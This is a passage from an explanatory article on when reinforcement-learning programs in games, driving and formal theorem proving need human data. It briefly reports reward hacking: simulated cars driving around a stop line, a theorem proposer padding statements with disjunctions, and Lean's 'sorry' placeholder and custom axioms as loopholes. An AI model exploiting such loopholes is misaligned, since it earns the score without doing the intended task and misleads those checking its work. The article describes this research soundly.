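The last two rows assume that the learner can reliably repeat a part of the strategy once it has earned a reward for it. With a reward after every five choices, it needs about 10⁵ tries for each of four parts, and these add up instead of multiplying. Intermediate rewards let the learner start learning without a complete success, while demonstrations address the same problem by making a complete success more likely.

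The example is harsher than StarCraft in some ways. Many strategies can win in StarCraft, and a beginner in self-play faces an equally bad opponent, so a small part of a good strategy may be enough. But self-play can also make exploration harder later. Once both sides have mastered ground units, a player who has learned only part of an aircraft strategy will lose to an opponent who sticks with ground units.

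If this explanation is right, programs should be able to learn complex games without human recordings when random play wins often enough or something else guides exploration, and several programs have done so.

### Hidden information without human games

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and good players have to bluff. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned to compete with human experts through self-play, but the best players were still stronger.

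*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that also learned from scratch. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and Ataraxos didn't adapt in response.

Ataraxos also has a KL penalty, but its anchor policy for moves picks a movable piece at random, then a random legal move for that piece. The penalty is strong early in training and gradually weakens. When Sokota and colleagues weakened it too quickly, the program's play became less varied, stopped improving, and was often easy to exploit. The penalty and carefully limited updates also kept self-play from going in cycles, without a league like AlphaStar's.

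Ataraxos played 163 million training games, but training cost only a few thousand dollars because the researchers had written a very fast simulator. Its success suggests that neither hidden information nor cyclical strategies make human games necessary. But exploration is easier in Stratego than in StarCraft. A Stratego player moves one piece per turn, and random play evidently produced enough wins for learning to start.

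### Rewards and scripts in Dota 2

Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, is closer to StarCraft. Each player controls a hero, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the enemy base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game, choosing each time from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions on average. In 2019, without ever having imitated human games, it beat the world champions 2–0 in a version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes.

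Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used shaped rewards instead of demonstrations. Shaped rewards are extra rewards for progress towards the real goal. They wrote a list of 21 at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota 2. Winning earned 5 points, destroying a tower between 2.25 and 4.5, and each unit of gold 0.006. A hero lost 1 point for dying and 0.15 for every second in the wrong part of the map.

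Players in both Dota 2 and StarCraft have to decide what to acquire and in what order. AlphaStar learned this with the help of human replays, while OpenAI Five followed handwritten scripts for buying items and choosing which abilities to improve. OpenAI Five did use one statistic from human games, how often players buy each item, to vary its purchases during training. It still relied on people's knowledge of the game, but through rewards and scripts instead of recordings.

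Berner and colleagues also tried a small training run with rewards only for winning and losing. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for their hand-programmed bot and 254 for the version that beat the champions. On this scale, a gap of 8.3 means the stronger player wins about 80% of the time. The run improved much more slowly than one with shaped rewards, but it still learned, unlike AlphaStar without human data.

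Part of the reason may be that Dota 2 gives a beginner more help. Computer-controlled soldiers keep marching on both bases and attacking whatever is in their way, so a game can progress even when the players play very badly. The scripts presumably helped too, since they remained in place.

### Starting closer to the goal

A more recent test comes from Generals.io, a simpler strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, raise armies and try to capture each other's base. Most of the map is hidden, and both players move at the same time. A previous program that learned from expert replays and shaped rewards reached the top 25 on the public leaderboard.

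In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped both. Their program started from random play, and its only reward was for winning or losing. This didn't work on a full-sized map, because a random player rarely finds the enemy base. So they started with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages, moving to the next stage once the program beat a random opponent at least 60% of the time.

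After a week of training on four GPUs, the program ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings and beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67. It also won 22 of 23 games against the earlier program and lost the other because of a connection failure. The researchers helped the program explore mainly by choosing where practice games should begin, which required some knowledge of the game but not of how to play it well.

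Straka and colleagues tested shaped rewards separately. The rewards gave the program a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training and 90 after 48 hours. In this game, at least, they seem to speed up training more than they raise the level the program can eventually reach.

The result makes it more plausible that StarCraft could be learned from scratch, but Generals.io is a much smaller problem. It has fewer than 5,000 possible actions per turn on its largest map, and no equivalent of StarCraft's many unit types and technologies. Moving the bases closer together would help an untrained StarCraft agent find the enemy, but the agent would still have to learn to build an air force some other way.

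### A long chain of steps in Minecraft

Minecraft has no opponent, but to find a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to get stone for a better one, smelt iron and then dig deep underground. With a normal mouse and keyboard, getting even one log requires facing a tree and holding the attack button for 60 consecutive time steps. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) estimate that a random policy facing a tree has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in 10¹⁸.

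The researchers turned to online videos, which show what players did but not which keys they pressed. They paid players to record about 2,000 hours of games along with their key presses and mouse movements, then trained a network on these recordings to infer the actions in a video. They used the network to label 70,000 hours of online video, trained a policy to imitate the labeled play, and then trained it further with RL. The best version collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games.

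RL from a random start earned almost no reward, although it was offered the same rewards for each item along the way. Those rewards were too far apart for it to reach even the first log. The KL penalty was also important, as in AlphaStar, and progress stopped early without it. Baker and colleagues think that while the policy was learning to chop wood, it lost skills from the videos that it would have needed later.

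DreamerV3 then found diamonds without any videos. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave it easier controls as well as its twelve milestone rewards. DreamerV3 could break a block without holding down a key for long, and craft an item with a single command instead of dragging materials around a menu. These changes removed the obstacle that had made RL from a random start fail in the earlier work.

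DreamerV3 also learns a world model, a network that predicts the observation and reward that will follow each action. The policy trains on sequences that the world model generates. Because the world model learns from every observation, it can improve even when there are no rewards. In tests on other tasks, learning from observations contributed more to DreamerV3's performance than learning to predict rewards did.

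Hafner and colleagues trained three standard RL methods with the same controls and rewards as DreamerV3. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per game, while the others averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 and never found a diamond. Much of the progress therefore came from easier controls and frequent rewards, and the rest came from DreamerV3's learning method.

All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond, but by the end of training they found one in only 0.4% of games, even though each game could last 30 minutes. The video-trained program found diamonds far more reliably, despite having harder controls. But it used 720 GPUs for nine days just to learn from the videos, while each DreamerV3 run used one GPU for the same time.

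DreamerV3 could fail safely because nothing is lost when a Minecraft character dies. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) ruled out practice in the real game for its successor, Dreamer 4, to mimic training a robot whose early mistakes could be dangerous. Human recordings then became essential again. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Dreamer 4 learned its world model from about 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft. Its policy also began by imitating people, and a KL penalty discouraged it from departing from that imitation while it practised inside the world model. It became the first program to obtain diamonds without practising in the game itself.

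## Diplomacy, Hanabi and driving, where success depends on human conventions

In StarCraft and Minecraft, human recordings helped programs find strategies they would otherwise have missed. In tasks that involve working with people, a program can find an excellent strategy by itself and still fail because the people it works with use a different one.

### A game with two perfect solutions

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each keeps left or keeps right, and both score 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. If the first keeps left with probability p and the second with probability q, their average score is

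pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

In self-play, both drivers use the same policy, so p = q and the score is p² + (1 − p)². The score is lowest when p = 0.5, where it is also 0.5. Once chance moves p slightly away from 0.5, moving it further in the same direction raises the score. Training ends with everyone on the left or everyone on the right, and both outcomes score perfectly.

When drivers from two separately trained populations are paired, half the time their populations will have settled on opposite sides of the road, and the drivers score 0. More training doesn't help, because each population already has a perfect score and its own games contain no sign that another convention exists. The odds get worse when success depends on more conventions. With ten independent two-way choices, two populations will agree on all of them only once in 1,024 times.

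In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so players who have learned different equilibria can still play each other without either doing worse. The proof relies on the fact that one player's best reply hurts the other. When two drivers choose which side of the road to use, a best reply helps the other driver. "Both left" and "both right" are both equilibria, but if one driver follows the first and the other follows the second, the result is worth nothing to either.

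### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to stack the cards of each of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. Good teams give hints extra meanings, such as "play this card now".

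Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 versions of a leading self-play program with different random seeds and network designs. Each version averaged 23.97 points when it played with itself, but pairs of different versions averaged 2.52. In one pair, the first program hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took the hint to mean "play your second card". Even in a tiny version of Hanabi, 30 self-play runs described in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) arrived at different conventions and failed when paired.

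Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, uses the fact that swapping the colours throughout Hanabi leaves the game unchanged. During training, each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so a private code such as "blue means discard" stops working. If J(π₁, π₂) is the team's average score when policies π₁ and π₂ play together, self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises

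E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling and E is the average over all of them. This raised the average score between different versions from 2.52 to 15.32. When the programs also had to learn to predict which of their own cards were playable, the score reached 22.07, compared with 17.65 for that extra task without other-play.

A simpler game shows how other-play works. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine look alike and are worth 1 point each, while the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained with self-play learns to pull one of the nine, which a stranger will match about one time in nine. An agent trained with other-play learns to pull the tenth because it is the only lever that both players can distinguish from the others.

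The two drivers have no option that stands out from the others, as the tenth lever does. Under other-play, every policy in their game has an average score of exactly 0.5, because a random relabelling turns left into right half the time. Other-play can steer a program away from arbitrary conventions, but it can't reveal which one people have adopted.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play program and one with a self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The self-play program was the best of several at playing with separately trained copies of its own design, averaging 20.99, so playing well with other programs did not guarantee playing well with people. The other-play program also scored much lower with people than with programs, though some of that gap may reflect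 the players' own mistakes, since none was an expert.

Designers who know which convention they want can sometimes get it by rewarding it in training. Other-play programs tend to use hints about rank to tell a partner to play a card. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) added a reward of 0.25 for every colour hint to get a program that used colour instead.

### Diplomacy

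In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Players therefore need allies, although only one can win. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must work out each other's intentions from the moves.

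In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human games or shaped rewards. They first tried a two-player version, France against Austria, in which DORA averaged 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. A turn in Diplomacy often offers more than 10²⁰ possible actions, and DORA explored them by taking moves it already rated highly and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. The result shows that a game can have a vast number of actions without requiring human data.

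The results were different in the seven-player game. It is still zero-sum, but equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games are guaranteed to be interchangeable only when there are two players. In the table, SearchBot is a program that learned from human games and also searches one move ahead. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

| One player | Six opponents | The one player's score |
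|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play from a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play from a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

Each kind of program did well among players of its own kind, and outsiders did badly, even when the outsider was DORA with a different random seed. Bakhtin and colleagues take this as evidence that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria. DORA could still beat weak players, scoring 22.8% against six copies of an older program that only imitated people. Not every game with more than two players has this problem. Self-play produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players don't depend on allies in the same way.

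The next program, Diplodocus, stayed close to human play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), each player i maximises

u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ),

where u is the player's expected result, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies and τᵢ is an anchor policy that imitates people. λ does the same job as β in the noughts-and-crosses example. For most of the game, Diplodocus predicts the other players by assuming values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001. It thus expects roughly human behaviour from others and looks for a strong response.

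In a 200-game tournament, each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd, with 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. But three experts reviewed the games without knowing who was who, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

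Starting from human play wasn't enough. Against a mixed group of other programs, DORA scored 13%, a version that started from imitation scored 15%, and Diplodocus, which was penalized for departing from human play, scored 28–29%. Without this penalty, programs drifted away from human play and became worse at predicting people's moves as training went on. AlphaStar used a similar penalty to help it explore. In Diplomacy, the penalty would be useful even if programs needed no help exploring, because it keeps them following the conventions people use.

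Language is the extreme case of a human convention. As Bakhtin and colleagues note, a program that invented its own way of communicating through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. Meta's Cicero, presented later in 2022, plays the full version of Diplomacy, including negotiation. It combines the same kind of planning with a language model trained on human players' messages.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

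Drivers pursue their own goals but must also coordinate with each other, and their mistakes can have serious consequences. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data is needed to anchor self-play to human conventions. They call their method spiced self-play.

They first trained anchor policies to imitate 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings. They copied only the Waymo car in each recording, with an expert human driver at the wheel. They then trained a new policy from scratch by self-play. A car earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and nothing in the reward concerned lanes, speed or giving way. The training loss was

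L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[ KL( τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o) ) ].

L_PPO is the loss of proximal policy optimisation, a standard RL algorithm, and θ is the network's weights. The second term compares the anchor τ with the policy π_θ, averaged over the observations o collected as the policy drives. λ was 0.075.

The KL term is computed in the opposite direction from the one in Diplomacy. It grows when the policy rarely takes an action that the anchor often takes, but it doesn't rule out actions that the anchor never takes. If the anchor waits at a junction 90% of the time, a policy that waits 50% of the time gets a penalty of 0.03, and one that waits 10% of the time gets a penalty of 0.13.

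Each policy trained for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues then tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes. In each scene, the policy controlled one car and everything else repeated its recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. SMART, the imitation model in the comparison, is a leading model of traffic and was trained on the whole training set, which contains 52 days of data.

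| Training | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
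| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding an anchor policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of imitation on the full dataset. The remaining collisions were also milder. With an anchor, 2.0% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3% without one. The anchor helped even though it drove poorly by itself, reaching its goal without incident in only 37% of scenes.

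The gains were less impressive on other measures. Every anchor made the car leave the road more often, so with 30 minutes of data the share of trips without incident barely changed. With 10 minutes, at-fault collisions fell but total collisions rose, because collisions that weren't the policy's fault increased from 0.6% to 2.5%. This may be because anchored cars drive more slowly (the average trip took 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8) and recorded traffic can't brake for them. Slower driving may also explain part of the fall in at-fault collisions. Testing plain self-play with a penalty for speeding would have helped separate the effect of speed from the anchor's other effects.

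The anchored policy did not outperform imitation everywhere. In the 200 scenes where the car's path crossed the most other paths, the at-fault rate was 2.6% for the policy with the 30-minute anchor, 2.7% for imitation on the full dataset, and 4.9% for the policy trained without an anchor. No person responded to the cars' actions, so the study tests whether a policy fits in with recorded human traffic, which is only part of coordinating with people.

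The 30-minute figure also excludes much of the human data. The maps, starting positions and destinations for self-play came from up to 50,000 Waymo recordings, or about 125 hours of traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues used only ten recordings, the at-fault rate was 14% even with the 30-minute anchor. The recordings can also reveal driving conventions. For example, a car that starts in the right-hand lane, with a destination further along the same lane, hardly needs a demonstration to learn which side to drive on.

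Earlier work used more demonstrations. *SPACeR* (2025) anchored self-play to a large imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a driving policy to a new city through self-play on the city's maps, with no demonstrations from that city.

### Writing the conventions into the reward

GIGAFLOW, a self-play system for driving, used no human demonstrations. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training its policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, which took less than ten days on eight GPUs. The policy was rewarded for reaching goals and for staying centred in its lane and aligned with it. It was penalised for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating or braking too sharply. The weights on these rewards varied from car to car,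 so the policy practised among both cautious and reckless drivers.

GIGAFLOW set records on three driving benchmarks, beating programs specialised for each one. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and its developers judged that it could have avoided only five. But the other vehicles in these benchmarks mostly followed simple programmed rules, so the results are better evidence of robust driving than of agreement with people. GIGAFLOW also averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in its own simulator, but there the same policy drove every car, so this result, like the perfect self-play score in the two-driver game, shows how well the policy drives with copies of itself.

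Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it and describe this approach as laborious and brittle. (Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers.) Either way, people supplied some of the conventions, since the lanes on GIGAFLOW's maps have a direction and the reward favours following it. Training also included mirrored maps, so the policy could learn to infer the correct side of the road from the map it was given.

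The best evidence that rewards can replace demonstrations comes from *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a system from Applied Intuition. Its simulator fills real road maps with traffic, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, and penalises each violation of the main traffic rules. The resulting policy was the first fully learned one to top both a standard planning benchmark and a harder one built around unusual interactions. In a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, TerraZero was competitive with the strongest self-play method that used an anchor. Wu and colleagues report that it also learned to drive on the left "without explicit supervision", though their maps include cities with left-hand traffic and the simulator penalises driving against the direction of a lane.

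In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a real car. Their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on one benchmark, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. Scale may account for much of the difference, because their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on at most 630 years of driving rather than 9,500.

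However, some of the failures came from the reward. Cars lost points for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane. In 16% of the red-light violations the researchers examined, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

The Tartu cars also developed their own approach to giving way, which they were not explicitly rewarded for doing. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that should have yielded. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other in a way that had little to do with the traffic rules, and a human driver on the main road would not expect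 it.

### What the reward leaves open

These tasks all have underspecified rewards, so policies that people would consider very different can earn equally high scores. Which one RL finds depends on things nobody chose for that purpose, such as the random seed or RL's usual practice of weighting early rewards more than later ones. That weighting is one reason the driving policies without an anchor hurried. Further self-play can make a policy better at its own conventions without bringing them closer to people's.

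The reward may leave out only a small amount of information about human conventions. For example, one bit is enough to specify which side of the road to drive on. This would explain why 30 minutes of human driving was enough to improve a policy that had learned to steer and avoid obstacles through self-play, and why increasing that to 30 hours added little. The imitation model needed far more recordings because it had to learn both the skills and the conventions from them.

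Designers can put the same information into a reward or a map, but only if they know the convention and can write a test for it. Sisask and colleagues wrote a test for running a red light, though it had a loophole. They have not yet found a general way to tell whether a car yielded, and they suggest combining self-play with human data for that kind of behaviour.

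## Theorem proving, where the checker is exact but problems must come from somewhere

A computer can check exactly whether a mathematical proof is correct if the proof is written in a formal language. A theorem prover can therefore learn from its own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did from its own games. But the prover also needs good problems to practise on, and the rules of logic don't supply them.

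### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a language for writing mathematics with software that checks it. In Lean, every statement specifies a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that kind. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a pair, a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns the pair in reverse order. Lean checks the proof by determining what kind of object the function returns and comparing it with the kind the statement specifies. A long proof contains many such steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them all.

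People usually build these objects with tactics, short commands that each advance the proof by a step. After each tactic, Lean displays the available facts and the remaining goals. A proof can also cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library with more than 700 contributors. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

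Lean makes a good source of rewards because it accepts every valid proof and rejects every invalid one, however strange or persuasive the argument. But it also lets users fill gaps in unfinished work with a placeholder, "sorry", and add their own axioms, so a carelessly designed reward would teach a system to use these loopholes. DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), rejects any tactic that uses the placeholder and checks that each finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

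The kernel could also contain a bug that lets a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found several such bugs in Lean and other proof assistants this year, as AI models became good at looking for them. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. The usual protection is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, and Breitner has built one with a formal proof of its own reliability.

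### No opponent and no starting position

In Go, self-play keeps practice at the right level by giving the learner an equally strong opponent, but theorem proving has no opponent. A prover that works through a fixed list of problems will solve the easy ones every time and the hardest ones never, and it learns little from either.

Theorem proving also has no equivalent of Go's empty board. Hubert and colleagues point out that it has no single starting position from which self-play could reach everything else. A program could start from the axioms and apply the rules of logic at random, but it would mostly produce true statements of no interest, such as 2 + 3 = 5 or "P implies P or Q", and would be extremely unlikely to come across a good olympiad problem. Something has to choose problems for the prover, and choose harder ones as the prover improves.

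### What people gave AlphaProof

AlphaProof combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, in which the moves are tactics. The network suggests several tactics at a time and estimates how many more the proof will need. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which encourages short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need three and seven more steps, the position scores −7, because only the longest branch counts.

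AlphaProof generated most of its training proofs itself, but people contributed at nearly every stage:

| Human input | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematical text | 300 billion tokens | Pretraining the network |
| Proof steps from Mathlib | 300,000 | Learning to use Lean and to judge how hard a goal is |
| Problems in ordinary language | About 1 million | Source of 80 million formal problems |
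| Problems that experts translated into Lean | About 2,500 | Teaching a language model to translate the rest |
| Problems paired with useful variants | 791 | Showing a language model how to invent practice problems |

A version of Gemini, Google's language model trained on human text, did the translating. It wrote many formal versions of each problem, turning 1 million problems into 80 million. To improve the translator, the researchers took problems that already had a correct Lean version and had AlphaProof try to prove that Gemini's version was equivalent. When AlphaProof succeeded, the translation became a new training example.

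The final translator was right on its first attempt for only 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems, so many of the 80 million statements probably differ from the problems they came from. These errors hardly matter for training, because training randomly assigns AlphaProof either to prove or to disprove each statement. For example, a translation might omit the condition that n is positive, making the statement false when n = 0. AlphaProof would learn nothing from this statement if it could only attempt proofs, but it can learn by disproving it. A disproof is a proof of the opposite statement, so Lean can check it in the same way.

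A program called the matchmaker keeps problems at a suitable difficulty, as an equal opponent does in Go. It favours new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only on some attempts. It gives lower priority to problems that AlphaProof always or never proves, and longer searches to problems with recent failures. The network learns only from successful proofs and disproofs. Throughout training, a tenth of its examples come from human proofs in Mathlib.

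Hubert and colleagues put the main RL training at about 80,000 TPU days, where a TPU day is one Google AI chip running for a day. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU days, whereas Go needed no compute for an equivalent step.

### Learning from variants of one problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train on that problem specifically. Gemini writes variants of it, including simpler versions, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. It then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these variants and the original problem, using the same RL method as before.

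The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved on three benchmarks, which cover high-school competitions, non-geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), and the undergraduate Putnam competition.

| Computation per problem | High school | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
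| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. Training on variants clearly helps, but the longest runs used 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the variants from that of the extra computation.

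At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of them after two to three days of training on each. One was the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini guessed 500 answers, and AlphaProof disproved about 99% of the wrong guesses on two of the problems but only 7% on the third.

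AlphaProof was weakest in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It solved 20% of past olympiad problems in that area, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory. The translator had also done worst in combinatorics, correctly translating only a third of the sampled problems. A poor supply of practice problems may have held AlphaProof back, or combinatorics may simply be harder to express in Lean and to prove. Even the experts failed to translate one of the 2024 combinatorics problems into Lean on the first day.

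### Making geometry problems backwards

DeepMind's first AlphaGeometry, presented in January 2024, needed no human-written problems or proofs for training. A program drew random arrangements of points, lines and circles, and a deduction engine derived every fact it could about them. For each fact, the program traced which parts of the drawing its proof had used.

Some proofs needed an extra point or line that the statement didn't mention. Finding such additions is the creative part of many geometry proofs, and a language model trained on about 100 million of these synthetic theorems learned to suggest them. With the deduction engine filling in the remaining steps, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems.

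Each problem came with its own solution, so AlphaGeometry never had to search for a first success. The method works because olympiad geometry has a small vocabulary and a fixed set of human-written deduction rules, and because random diagrams contain many facts that resemble olympiad problems. Number theory and analysis have no comparable engine. AlphaProof couldn't easily handle geometry either, because Mathlib lacked so many of the necessary concepts that Hubert and colleagues found it impractical even to state many olympiad geometry problems in Lean.

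### Systems that invent their own theorems

In a more general approach, a proposer generates statements and a solver tries to prove them. Of these systems, Minimo (2024) relies least on human mathematics. It starts with only the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic or group theory, generates statements that it estimates to be difficult but provable, and learns from its attempts to prove them. Minimo shows that learning can start without human theorems, though only in very elementary mathematics.

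STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), a 2025 system, starts with a language model that can already write Lean. Its proposer takes a theorem that the solver has proved and generates a related one.

In both cases, the proposer aims for statements at the edge of the solver's ability. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that rewarding the proposer for difficulty alone eventually fails, because there are many ways to make a statement difficult without making it useful. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with 3,323 target problems, which a program had translated into Lean from human problems at school to undergraduate level. For each unsolved target, the proposer writes a simpler, related statement, and the solver makes eight attempts to prove it. The proposer's reward is

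R = R_solve × R_guide.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, R_solve is 1 − s. It falls to zero if every attempt fails or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. R_guide comes from a third copy of the language model, the Guide, which scores the statement as

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the statement has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A statement scores zero if its total is negative or its complexity is 3 or 4.

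Suppose the solver proves a statement in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. Then R_solve is 0.75, R_guide is 6 and the reward is 4.5. A statement that the solver proves only once has a higher R_solve, 0.875, but if the Guide gives it 3 for complexity, its reward is 0.

Bailey and colleagues compared self-play with ordinary RL on the same targets, using the best of three RL methods they had tuned. They fitted curves to the results and estimated that self-play would eventually reach a solve rate 7% higher. One RL run never solved 1,346 of the targets, and self-play solved almost 10% of those. This comparison somewhat favours self-play, because it includes only problems that RL run had missed, and the self-play run lasted twice as long.

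After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter system had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model that made four attempts at each. But the smaller model had made up to 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on its successes. The result shows that long practice on particular problems can make up for smaller size, though it is weak evidence of which model is better at new problems.

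### When nobody judges the problems

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer began to produce long chains of alternatives, such as "A or B or C or D". Over 80% of its statements eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Such a statement is true if any part of it is true, so the solver probably spends its effort finding a part it can prove. The proposer was reward hacking, because it earned its reward by producing these statements. The solver had many more provable statements to train on than before, but it solved fewer targets.

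However, the solver got only slightly worse without the Guide. Its estimated eventual solve rate fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. It still did much better than RL.

Removing the targets from the proposer's instructions as well had a far larger effect. The proposer still produced difficult statements, but they were useless for solving the targets, and the system did no better than RL. A third version kept the targets but never trained the proposer, much like AlphaProof's use of Gemini. It did better than RL but worse than the version without the Guide, because the solver could soon solve everything the fixed proposer was likely to write. In this experiment, giving the proposer the problems people wanted solved mattered more than having a judge of quality.

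### Who decides what is worth proving

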